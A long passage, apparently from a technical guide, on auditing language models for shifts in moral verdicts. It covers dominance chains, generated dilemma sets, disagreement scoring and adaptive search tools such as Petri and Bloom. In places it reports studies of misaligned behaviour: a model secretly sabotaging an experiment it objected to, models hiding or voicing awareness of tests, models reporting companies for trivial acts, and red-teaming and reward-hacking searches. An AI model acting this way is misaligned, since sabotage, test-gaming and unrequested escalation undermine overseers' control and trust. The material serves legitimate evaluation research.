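The second and third verdicts are settled even though nobody put those cases on the list. The chain stops at the fourth case because the disclosure now does some good, and dominance doesn't determine whether the neighbour's treatment outweighs the broken promise and the lost job.

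An auditor can also start from a case where the act is permissible. If a doctor may warn an exposed person with the patient's consent, the doctor may also do so when the warning would prevent a more serious illness. But removing the patient's consent makes the act worse, and a worse act isn't necessarily permissible. So neither chain of inferences settles the contested case, in which the doctor warns someone against the patient's wishes.

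Any version that passes the anchors and obeys dominance must also give the settled verdict on every case the chains reach, so a coherent change can reverse verdicts only outside that region. In the animal example, the region covers harm to at most one animal and harm to a hundred or more, so all the reversals fell between those two ranges. A case that dominance reaches is at least as clear as the anchor it came from. Dominance can add many unlisted cases, but it doesn't settle close calls, which depend on how much one consideration weighs against another.

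### Features that change sides

The chain assumes that breaking a promise makes the doctor's act worse. Moral particularists deny that anyone can assume this in general. Their best-known advocate, Jonathan Dancy, defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts against an act in one case may be irrelevant in another and count in favour of the act in a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example that breaking the law is often a reason against an act, but can be a reason for it if the aim is to protest against a law that intrudes on private life. Similarly, wiping a person's brow is considerate, but that is no reason to do it for a torturer at work.

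On this view, if a feature matters in one case, that suggests only that it might matter in another. A person's judgments are consistent as long as they could all be true together. A model that condemned harm to five animals but permitted the same harm to eight would not necessarily contradict itself, although particularists agree that some relevant difference between the cases must justify the different verdicts.

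This is a strong objection to applying dominance automatically. A program that assumed that breaking a promise always makes an act worse would be wrong if the patient had extracted the promise with threats. One reply is to write the exception into the rule, so that only freely made promises count. Particularists answer that the exceptions may never end. A promise to do something immoral, for example, would need another.

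But the chain only needs people to compare two particular cases and agree that the second is worse. A particularist can do that without a rule about all promises. Some features may also have a default status, an idea from Dancy's own work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). If pain is bad by default, its badness needs no further explanation, but any case in which it isn't bad does. An auditor could therefore accept a step that only adds suffering unless a reviewer can name something in the case that cancels the suffering's usual importance.

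So particularism makes anchors harder to extend, but doesn't rule out extending them. It is also a reason to keep chains short, because an added feature may change how the existing ones count. If each step had an independent 5% chance of being mistaken, a chain of ten steps would be free of mistakes only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60).

### Coherence as evidence

Coherent change raises a version of an old objection to the theory that beliefs are justified by fitting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains that any coherent system of beliefs has conceivable rivals that are just as coherent but incompatible with it. Coherence alone can't show which is true. The old and new versions of the animal model are rivals of this kind.

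Richard Brandt made the same objection to reflective equilibrium. A person's confidence in a moral judgment doesn't show that the judgment is credible, so the final equilibrium could be a coherent fiction. Someone who starts out convinced that random killing is a duty might still believe it at the end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders reply that considering a wide range of principles and arguments makes the result more credible. That reply gives little support to a consistency check, which tests whether a model's verdicts fit together, not how the model arrived at them.

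Coherence can still strengthen evidence that already has some value. Suppose several witnesses independently report the same event, which was 50% likely beforehand. If each witness would report it 60% of the time when it happened and 40% when it didn't, one report raises the probability to 60%, two raise it to 69% and five to 88%. If each witness is equally likely to report the event whether or not it happened, the probability stays at 50% however many agree. Erik Olsson proved for two witnesses that agreement between independent reports adds no credibility when neither report has any on its own.

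Anchors can supply some of that initial credibility, but a model's verdicts are not independent of one another. In the animal example, a single weight determines the verdicts at N = 3, N = 4 and N = 5. Once an auditor knows that the model applies one weight throughout, the agreement between those verdicts is no evidence that the weight is right.

Adding more kinds of consistency check may not solve the problem either. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) considers methods that look for a model's knowledge by searching its internal activity for patterns that behave consistently. A model trained on human writing probably also represents the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, and those can pass the same consistency tests. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) likewise concludes that coherence is not enough to identify a model's beliefs.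 This suggests that an update could move a model's answers from one group's moral outlook to another's without creating contradictions for an audit to find.

### Which changes the checks can detect

The possible changes to the animal model show where the limit lies.

| What the new version does | Check that can detect it |
|---|---|
| Permits harm to three animals in one wording and condemns it in another | rewording |
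| Condemns harm to five animals but permits the same harm to eight | dominance between the two cases |
| States a limit of two animals but permits harm to three | stated principle against verdict |
| Condemns harm to a hundred animals but permits the same harm to 150 | anchor extended by dominance |
| Gives every animal a fifth of its former weight and adjusts its stated limit to match | none |
| Adopts another coherent outlook that agrees on the anchors | none |

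The first four changes affect some verdicts or statements and leave related ones alone, which can create contradictions. An auditor needs to run the same checks on the old version, because a contradiction in the new one may have been there before the update. Even if the new version fails fewer checks, its values may have changed, because an update can remove a contradiction by reversing either of the two conflicting verdicts. To detect the last two changes, the auditor has to compare the old and new versions' verdicts on the same cases.

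## Generating new dilemmas from lists of values

To compare two versions of a model, an auditor needs many cases that no anchor settles. A person can write a few hundred by hand, but a language model can write hundreds of thousands if its instructions vary. A list of values is a convenient way to vary them. A program picks two values from the list, such as privacy and public safety, and a model writes a situation in which it is hard to respect both.

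In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) produced more than 410,000 cases this way to look for gaps in model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their models should behave. An auditor can use the same pipeline to look for value drift.

### From 3,307 values to 410,000 requests

The list came from an earlier Anthropic study, which identified 3,307 values in Claude's side of real conversations. Zhang and colleagues sampled 150,000 random pairs, about 2.7% of all possible pairs. They prompted Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, each for about a third of the pairs, to write a user's question that an assistant could answer only by trading one value off against the other. For "social equity" and "business effectiveness", the question was whether an internet company should charge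 poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones.

These first questions were often too neutral to push a model towards either side, so the researchers had each one rewritten twice, with the user strongly favouring a different value of the pair each time. Three versions for each of 150,000 pairs would make 450,000 requests. A little over 410,000 remained after the researchers removed refusals and incomplete outputs.

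Many of these requests are for a piece of work, not a moral judgment. In one, a user asks for a paragraph telling the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The response shows which value the model favours, but an auditor who wants a moral judgment would have to ask the model whether writing the paragraph is acceptable.

In about two thirds of the requests, the user has also already taken a side. In the Reddit study, remarks of that kind alone changed verdicts. An auditor can test for this effect by comparing the three versions to see whether the model's verdict changes to match the user's opinion.

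### Removing near-duplicates

Random pairs still produce many similar requests, so Zhang and colleagues thinned them out using embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. They started with a random request, then repeatedly added the one farthest from all those already selected, stopping when every remaining request was within a set distance of a selected one. This favours unusual cases, which a random sample would mostly miss.

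About 300,000 requests remained with a cut-off of 0.4, which is a lenient standard. For example, in two requests that are 0.4 apart, one parent wonders whether to become chief executive of a start-up and the other whether to co-found one. Both have two young children, grew up with a father who was always at work, and would have to work 70 to 80 hours a week. The researchers estimate that at least 150,000 requests differ in topic or in the opinion the user starts with.

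For the final selection, they multiplied each request's distance from its nearest selected neighbour by a score for how much models disagreed about it, and stopped when this product fell to 0.8. A request with a disagreement score of 2 therefore needs a distance of only about 0.4, while one with a score of 1 needs 0.8. Among similar requests, the procedure tends to keep the one models disagree about most.

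### Scoring how far models disagree

Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Newer models have since replaced them. Asking a judge model directly for a number gives unreliable scores, so Zhang and colleagues first had Claude 4 Opus describe seven ways of responding to each request, ranging from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), with a separate set for each of the two values. A judge model then matched every response to the closest description. It saw all twelve responses together, each labelled with the name of the model that wrote it, and the names could have affected the scores.

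Let rᵢᵛ be the score of model i's response on value v. For a request x and a group of models M, the disagreement is the larger of two standard deviations:

D(x, M) = max over v ∈ {v₁, v₂} of SD({rᵢᵛ : i ∈ M}).

Suppose twelve models advise the doctor who could break a patient's confidence to warn others of an infection, and receive these invented scores.

| Value | Scores of the twelve models | Mean | Standard deviation |
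|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 3 | 1.96 |
| Preventing infection | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 0.91 |

For confidentiality, the squared distances from the mean add up to 46, so the disagreement score is the square root of 46/12, or 1.96. The researchers counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement. A standard deviation can't exceed half the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so a disagreement score of 1.5 means those two scores are at least 3 points apart, the distance from neutral to an extreme.

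The measure can miss one model that differs from the rest. If eleven models score 5 and the twelfth scores 0, the standard deviation is 1.38, which is below the cut-off. An auditor who cares about one model should therefore also calculate D for pairs that include it. For a pair, D is half the gap between the two scores. Zhang and colleagues did this for some pairs and, after removing near-duplicates, found 9,245 requests on which Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet differed strongly.

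More than 220,000 of the roughly 300,000 requests produced a significant difference between at least two of the twelve models, and more than 70,000 produced strong divergence across most of them. Some of that divergence is probably noise, because the formula uses only one response per model and doesn't adjust for the noise floor.

### What disagreement can stand in for

Disagreement between models can show that their training has not settled a case, even when nobody knows the right verdict. Machine-learning researchers have long used this idea in a method called "query by committee". They train several models on the same task, find the examples on which the models disagree, and ask a person to label only those.

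The animal example shows why such cases suit an audit. Suppose four models give each animal a weight of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. All four permit harm to one or two animals, and all four condemn harm to eleven or more. They disagree only from N = 3 to N = 10, the same range where verdicts reversed when an update lowered the weight from 0.5 to 0.1. The auditor can find that range without deciding how much an animal should count.

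Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement also indicates faults. They took responses from the five OpenAI models and asked three judge models whether each response complied with OpenAI's published specification. A response failed if most judges called it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Outcome | Random requests | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the five OpenAI models |
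|---|---|---|---|
| All five models comply | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The last row is the most informative. When responses vary widely, one would expect at least one to comply with the specification, so a request on which all five fail may expose a conflict in the specification. For example, it requires models to assume that users mean well but also to withhold dangerous information, and a researcher's request for risky material can make it impossible to do both.

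The paper reports that such failures are 5 to 13 times as common where models disagree. The lower figure comes from comparing the last column with random requests (5.1% against 1.1%), and the upper from comparing the requests that had the most disagreement with those that had the least (9.7% against 0.7%). Even in the group with the most disagreement, for about 90% of requests, at least one model complied. Disagreement is a good way to choose which cases a person should review, but it is weak evidence that any given case contains a fault.

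The judges often disagreed as well. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The published figures show where this comes from. Pairs of judges gave the same answer 72.2% of the time on average, and they flagged about 40% of responses. Judges who flagged 40% at random would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time, so

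κ = (0.722 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42.

If one judge's objection is enough for a response to fail, the share of high-disagreement requests on which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%.

Models can also diverge for reasons that have little to do with values. For example, Claude 4 Opus refused to outline a course of study in synthetic biology because a separate safety filter blocked the subject. In a blog post about the work, Zhang and colleagues accept that differences in training, and not only gaps in the specification, could explain some of the divergence.

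### Cases on which all models err together

A filter that keeps only the cases on which models disagree discards every case on which they all make the same mistake. If all four models in the animal example give animals too little weight, they will agree that harming two of them is permissible, and the filter will drop that case.

Shared drift is just as hard to detect. Suppose all four developers train on similar new data and every weight falls to a tenth of what it was. All four models now judge harm to between 11 and 20 animals permissible, though they used to condemn it. The models agree on these cases both before and after the change, so a set of dilemmas chosen for disagreement at either time would include none of them.

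Zhang and colleagues found that all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which seems to break the rules in their specification. Under the specification, models should present views from across the spectrum of opinion, and in a similar example the model should help a tobacco company without moral comment. The refusal may well be right and the specification wrong, but a search for disagreement between models would have missed the conflict in either case.

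Adding models to the committee helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a 2026 paper, examines correlated errors in panels of judge models. Under the formula for clustered samples, nine judges provide as much information as two independent ones when the average correlation between their errors is about 0.44. Ten of the twelve models in the stress test came from two companies, and models from the same company tended to favour the same values.

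An auditor can reduce the problem by adding a random sample of generated cases, chosen regardless of disagreement. Comparing the old and new versions' answers to these cases would then reveal shared drift. The comparison would not reveal a shared mistake that was there from the start, so people would have to judge the cases to find it.

### Rules, forum posts and prompts that forbid repetition

Some projects start from specific rules of conduct instead of single-word values. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *C-VARC*, compiled 257,609 rules based on China's official "core socialist values". To find conflicting rules, they kept pairs that had a topic similarity above 0.5 and that a language model trained to detect contradictions rated at least 80% likely to be contradictory. This left 80,901 pairs. A model wrote five dilemmas for each, or 404,505 in total.

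The generator produced more varied user queries when it received a rule as well as a value. In a set of 5,000 queries, the average similarity between a query and its nearest neighbour was 0.70 with the rule and 0.87 without it. But the contradiction filter may discard some of the best dilemmas. "Keep your patients' confidences" and "warn people in danger" don't contradict each other as sentences, but they do conflict in particular circumstances, as in Marcus's card game.

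Wu and colleagues gave 10,998 of the dilemmas to 17 models, and at least two models chose differently in 65.4% of them. This figure may overstate how often the dilemmas involve real conflict, because one stray answer out of 17 counts as disagreement. If each model independently departed from an obvious answer 6% of the time, at least one would do so in 1 − 0.94¹⁷ ≈ 65% of cases. The standard deviation used in the stress test is a better measure because a single stray answer affects it less.

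A developer can also start from its own specification. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* divides Anthropic's specification into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's into 197. A list of 205 has only 20,910 pairs, so an auditor could use them all. The resulting cases would cover only conflicts between principles that the developer had written down.

Dilemmas from real posts don't have a generating model's habits, and they can come with human opinions. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) presents 1,618 dilemmas from an online advice forum, each with the range of judgments people gave. Models matched those judgments much less closely on the dilemmas that people disagreed about most. The human judgments measure disagreement without relying on any model, so they are useful against the blind spot. But forum users don't represent everyone, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn about their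 own Reddit data, and a model may have seen the posts and replies in training.

Conversations with chatbots are closer to what an auditor wants to study, but few contain usable cases. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, searched the opening messages of 10,000 English conversations. A classifier found 92 requests for personal advice, of which 23 involved a conflict between values. At that rate, collecting 1,000 such cases would take about 435,000 conversations. The count excludes conflicts that arise later in a conversation or in other kinds of task.

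For smaller sets, researchers can tell the model not to repeat earlier dilemmas. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro for ten dilemmas at a time. Each new prompt included as many earlier dilemmas as would fit, with an instruction to avoid their themes. After 110 rounds they had 1,100 dilemmas, divided among high-stakes professional decisions, personal relationships and everyday etiquette. Because the list of earlier dilemmas grows with every round, the method would not work for hundreds of thousands of cases without some way to summarise the list.

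A grid of categories gives the auditor more control over the mix of dilemmas. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes dilemmas generated by combining a moral tension, a social relationship, a field of application and a complicating factor. The auditor can see which combinations have no cases, which is much harder with randomly paired values. However, a grid produces no dilemmas outside the chosen categories.

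### How a generator's habits limit the cases

The list of values covers some subjects more heavily than others. Suppose 40 of the 3,307 entries were variations on honesty, such as "transparency" and "candour", and only two concerned animals. A random sample of 150,000 pairs would then include about 3,600 involving honesty and about 180 involving animals. An auditor can correct this by grouping similar values and sampling evenly from the groups. Values missing from the list are harder to correct for. The list came from conversations with Claude, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it leans towards the values Claude expresses most strongly.

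The model that generates the dilemmas also biases them toward what it tends to write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 responses per prompt from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same prompt was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar responses, which suggests that using several generators adds less variety than one might expect.

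Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, showed that much of this similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Between 20% and 32% of response pairs that expressed different ideas still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs of the original responses exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains. When 15 newer models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river, though the models also made a wide range of rarer comparisons.

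In this reanalysis, similarity between embeddings was only a modest guide to whether two responses shared an idea, so removing near-duplicates by distance may keep the same dilemma in several settings and discard different dilemmas that share a setting. Asking for originality may not help much either. Prompts that told models to avoid clichés or the most predictable answer reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a change that could easily be chance. Supplying a new pair of values each time, or a list of themes already used, is probably more effective because it changes the task itself.

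Safety measures also blocked many requests for cases about serious biological and chemical risks, so these are under-represented in the stress test. Value drift could do the most damage in these areas, so people may have to write such cases themselves. For generated cases, an auditor should record which model wrote each one and report results separately for each generator. If verdicts reverse on 8% of one generator's cases and 2% of another's, the overall rate depends heavily on the share of cases from each.

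### Checking that a generated dilemma is real

A text can look like a dilemma and still have an easy way out. The doctor might be able to warn people without naming the patient, for instance. The logic program in *Consistency Is Not Validity* screens for this. A model first translates the situation P and the two duties, D₁ and D₂, into logic, and the program then tests three conditions:

- P and D₁ can both hold.
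- P and D₂ can both hold.
- P, D₁ and D₂ can't all hold together.

If an anonymous warning is possible, the third condition fails and the program rejects the case. It rejected 29 of 185 candidates. However, the program checks only the translation. If the model that wrote the translation left out the option of an anonymous warning, the program will certify the case as a dilemma even though a careful reader would immediately see a way out.

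Adding options to a dilemma is a more direct test. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a compromise and a reframed alternative to 307 two-option dilemmas. People and 15 models often preferred the compromise to either original option. A new version of a model may therefore reverse its choice between two options without changing the advice it gives users, if it would choose a third option over both. The auditor can screen for this by first asking the old version an open question about what to do.

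The two sides should also be comparably defensible. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had three judge models check that each generated scenario posed a genuine conflict, used balanced wording, and had each side express its intended value, and they discarded scenarios that failed. Both the generators and the judges were GPT models from OpenAI, so the judges may have missed faults typical of that family. A judge from another developer would be a better choice.

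Some cases raise no moral question. Jung and colleagues removed several unclear cases by hand from an existing collection, including a choice between donating flowers to a hospital and to an old people's home. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that many items in ETHICS, a widely used set of moral test questions, can be solved from the wording or from what is factually plausible. A model could answer those items correctly both before and after its values changed.

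People therefore need to read a random sample of the cases that pass the automatic checks. If a reviewer finds no faulty case among 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3% (since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%), which would mean about 12,000 faulty cases in a set of 410,000. The reviewer should also read every case that later produces a striking result, because the effect of a faulty dilemma can easily be mistaken for a change in values. Cases that pass can serve as starting points for a search that uses the tested model's answers to decide what to change next.

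## Searching for dilemmas that make a model change its verdict

An auditor searching for dilemmas that make a model change its verdict uses each answer to help choose the next dilemma. When such dilemmas are rare, this takes much less effort than sampling, in which the auditor chooses every dilemma before seeing any answers.

Suppose the auditor knows only that the earlier model that weighs harm to animals permits harm to one animal and condemns harm to a hundred. The auditor asks about 50 animals, and the model answers "wrong". The verdict must change somewhere below 50, so the auditor tries 25, then 13, 7, 4, 2 and 3. These seven questions show that the old version permits harm to two animals and condemns harm to three. Seven cases drawn at random from the 98 between one and a hundred animals would include both two and three less than 0.5% of the time. For the new version, six questions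 place the threshold between 10 and 11 animals. The weight of each animal must therefore have fallen from more than 1/3 to at most 1/10.

Halving the range works because these cases lie on one scale and the verdict changes only once along it. Most dilemmas differ in many ways at once, so the search needs a score that shows which cases are worth developing further.

### Scores that need no correct answer

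A search can use any of the signs of instability from the earlier checks as its score.

| What the search looks for | Score of a candidate case |
|---|---|
| Flips under rewording | Gap between the shares of "permissible" for two wordings |
| Contradictions | How often the verdicts on related cases break a rule such as dominance |
| Reversals between versions | Gap between the shares of "permissible" from the old and new versions |

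Software engineers call the last approach differential testing. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) explains that testers run several versions of a program on the same generated inputs and treat any difference in output as a possible bug. In a moral audit, people still have to decide whether the change is for the worse, as they do with a failed anchor.

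A search that keeps the dilemmas with the largest apparent changes in verdict can also keep some that changed only by chance. Suppose a model is equally likely to answer "wrong" or "permissible" on each of 1,000 dilemmas, and an update changes nothing. The auditor puts each dilemma to each version five times. The chance that one version answers "wrong" all five times and the other "permissible" all five times is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. About two of the 1,000 dilemmas would therefore look like complete reversals, and the search would select them. The auditor should retest every selected dilemma on both versions and count only the new answers as evidence.

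Another weakness of searching for flips is that the search favours paraphrases that change the case but that the judge model wrongly accepts as equivalent. Checking each paraphrase against the original therefore matters even more here than with a fixed set.

Existing adaptive tests of models' values mostly measure something other than whether a model changes its verdict. *Generative evolving testing*, the method in *Raising the Bar* (2024), estimates after each round how well a model conforms to human values, then generates new questions of matching difficulty. This requires a standard of conformity, which contested cases lack. *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) alters ethical questions to put models under pressure and scores the answers for risk and refusal.

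### A quality-diversity search, step by step

A search that always builds on its best case tends to end with many variations on one idea. A quality-diversity search avoids this by keeping the best case of each kind. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic loop, in which the search keeps an archive of solutions, selects some as parents, varies them, and uses the offspring to update the archive. In a common form called MAP-Elites, the archive is a grid, and each cell has room for one solution.

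An auditor could arrange moral dilemmas in a grid by the kind of harm and the relationship between the parties. In this invented example, each number is the score of the highest-scoring dilemma found so far for that cell. The score is the gap between the old and new versions of the model over ten runs each.

| Harm the act would do | Strangers | Relatives | Doctor and patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury or illness | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
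| Loss of money | 0.0 | 0.4 | empty |
| Exposure of a secret | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

One round of the search has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent, here the earlier case of the doctor whose patient has an infection (bottom right, 0.3).
2. A language model mutates the case by changing who is involved, what is at stake or some other feature.
3. A judge model assigns the new case to a cell and rejects it if it has an easy way out.
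4. Both versions of the tested model answer the new case ten times, which gives its score.
5. The new case enters the grid if its cell is empty or if it beats the case already there.

Three mutations of the doctor's case might turn out as follows.

| New case | Cell | Score | Score to beat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor warns only the patient's flatmate | Secret, doctor and patient | 0.2 | 0.3 | discarded |
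| The patient's sister gives the warning | Secret, relatives | 0.6 | 0.1 | replaces the old case |
| The doctor secretly overcharges a rich patient to treat a poor one | Money, doctor and patient | 0.1 | none | fills the empty cell |

The overcharging case scores lower than its parent, so a search for the single best case would have dropped it. This search keeps it, and later mutations may turn it into a much stronger case. But a grid of categories cannot produce cases outside its axes, such as one about harm to animals.

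Most published results for these searches concern harmful content, and no one has yet shown that the method works as well for moral verdicts. Wang, Xue and colleagues arranged prompts by category of harm and style of request, and scored how unsafe the replies were. *RainbowPlus* (2025) and *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) also search for harmful or toxic output. In *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, Shelar (2026) scored toxicity from 0 to 1. Over five runs, a search that maintained several separate groups of prompts reached a peak of about 0.73, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary search, and covered more topics. The 95th percentile was almost the same for both (0.30 and 0.31), so the gain in toxicity was limited to rare, very high scores. Shelar used one small model and one toxicity scorer.

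Searching for reversed moral verdicts may be harder than searching for toxic replies. Toxicity rises by degrees, so the program can treat a slightly more toxic reply as progress. A reversal score can be zero for almost every case and then jump. In the animal example, both versions condemn harm to 50 animals and to 40, so the score stays at zero when the search moves from 50 to 40, even though that move leads towards the reversals. Replacing the verdict with a graded rating of how acceptable the act is could give the program gradual changes to follow.

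Researchers could test whether quality-diversity search transfers to this task by trying it on a model with a known change, such as Ji's workshop model, which was altered to give promises less weight. If it finds more of the reversed verdicts than random sampling does with the same number of questions, auditors would have a reason to use it.

### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for automated auditing, in October 2025. A researcher writes a short seed instruction describing what to investigate. An auditing model then plans a test, writes the tested model's system prompt, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools. After each reply, the auditing model can continue the conversation or roll it back and try another message, so Petri can search through different versions of a conversation. A judge model scores the finished transcripts so people can read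 the most worrying ones.

The first release used 111 seeds on 14 models. The seeds covered deception, sycophancy, encouragement of delusions, cooperation with harmful requests, self-preservation, power-seeking and reward hacking. These are mostly kinds of misconduct rather than contested moral questions. The closest to a dilemma was whether an AI agent should report evidence of wrongdoing it finds in a company's files. The models' choices depended heavily on how much freedom the system prompt gave them and whether the company's leaders were involved. Some models tried to report companies for dumping clean water in the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suggests that these models were following a familiar story pattern more than trying to prevent harm.

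Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that works on AI evaluation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* has 38 built-in scoring criteria, and users can write their own. To look for value drift, an auditor would need to add a criterion that records the model's verdict.

Once a search has found a behaviour, a companion tool called *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) measures how often it occurs. Bloom works in four stages. A model first studies a description of the behaviour (understanding) and writes scenarios meant to bring it out (ideation). It then plays the user and the tools in each scenario (rollout), and a judge scores the transcripts from 1 to 10 (judgment). Bloom reports the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. The researchers used it on 16 models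 to measure sycophancy towards delusional users, sabotage under instruction, self-preservation, and a model's bias towards itself when judging.

Gupta and colleagues checked the judge against 40 transcripts they had labelled by hand. The rank correlation with their labels was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, according to Anthropic's shorter account, 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B. The two Claude models had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying those models' mistakes. Forty transcripts is a small sample, and none of the labels concerned whether a moral verdict was right.

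Bloom also distinguished nine of ten deliberately altered models from their originals, including one with an altered attitude to animal welfare. In the tenth case, self-promotion, the original promoted itself about as much as the altered model. This is good evidence that Bloom can measure a trait someone has described in advance, but an auditor looking for value drift often doesn't know which trait to describe.

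The choice of auditing model also affects the results. When Gupta and colleagues gave different models the same scenarios to act out, the measured gap between an increasingly peppy model and its original was about six points with Opus 4.1 and about one point with GPT-5. An auditor comparing two versions should therefore use the same auditing model, as well as the same judge, for both.

### Evaluation awareness

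A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. This is a particular problem for Petri and Bloom, because another model invents the whole situation and may get details wrong.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) uses two methods to reduce evaluation awareness. A classifier checks each of the auditing model's moves and sends it back for rewriting if it looks implausible. The researchers also rewrote the seeds to add concrete background and make opportunities for bad behaviour less obvious. They tested both methods on ten models. For the Claude models, the median fall in evaluation awareness was 21.7% with the new seeds, 37.2% with the classifier and 47.3% with both. These falls are relative, so a model that had voiced suspicion in 20% of its conversations would still do so in 10.5% after a fall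 of 47.3%.

Those figures count only the suspicions that a model states. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, and Anthropic has no firm evidence of how much the measures reduce unspoken awareness. The measures also made several models take less initiative, apparently because the models overlooked opportunities that the researchers had hidden better. An auditor who switched to the new seeds between testing the old and new versions could mistake this drop in initiative for a difference between the versions.

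In an experiment Anthropic reported in March 2026, giving the auditing model real system prompts, tool definitions and code also made its audits more realistic. A model asked which of two transcripts came from real use picked the audit 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. It would pick the audit 50% of the time if it couldn't tell them apart. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, so greater realism doesn't always change the behaviour under test.

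Awareness of being tested doesn't always improve behaviour either. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put Gemini 3.1 Pro in a simulated laboratory where it had objected to an experiment. It secretly sabotaged the work in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion of a test, and in 4 of the 8 in which it did not. There were too few runs to show an effect in either direction.

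Short moral dilemmas look even more like test questions than Petri's simulations do. Comparing two versions of a model may still be fair if both are equally good at recognising the dilemmas as tests. But if an update makes the model better at this, some reversed verdicts may come from that improvement rather than from a change in its values. Putting the same dilemma inside a realistic request for advice would help to separate the two causes.

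### Verdicts that change during a conversation

Asking a model only once also misses changes that appear after a long exchange. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views, had them debate another model or read long texts, and then asked again. The debates covered 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety questions. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%. When the other model was told to persuade by offering information, GPT-5 changed 72.7%.

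Reading had a smaller effect. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political questions after reading long political texts, and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. Removing the sentences most relevant to a question did not consistently reduce the change, so the models may have been responding to a text's general outlook more than to particular facts.

The models' stated positions and actions changed differently. After the debates, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 changed their actions at almost the same rate (40.6% and 40.0%), although GPT-5 had changed its stated positions more than twice as often. With persuasion, stated positions changed in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. An auditor who asks only for verdicts, or stops after two rounds, could miss much of the effect.

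Geng and colleagues chose questions on which models from different companies often disagree, which are probably close calls for many of the models. They did not subtract the noise floor, so some of the changes would have happened without any debate. Noise probably does not explain all the changes, because GPT-5's agreement with a position also moved by an average of 29.2 points on a 100-point scale. A change is also not always a fault, because a good adviser responds to good arguments.

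Two versions of a model may give the same verdict at first but different verdicts after a long discussion, which matters for an audit. To test for this, the auditor can send both versions the same series of user messages and ask for a verdict at several points.

### Finding a case and estimating its frequency

A model may rarely change its verdict even if a search makes it do so on 90 of 100 dilemmas, because the search may have made many attempts on each one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain this problem using attack success rates, the share of harmful requests for which an attack draws out a harmful reply. One earlier study reported 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it counted its own method as successful if the best of 392 replies was harmful and allowed the rival only one reply.

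If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

| Chance of a flip per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |

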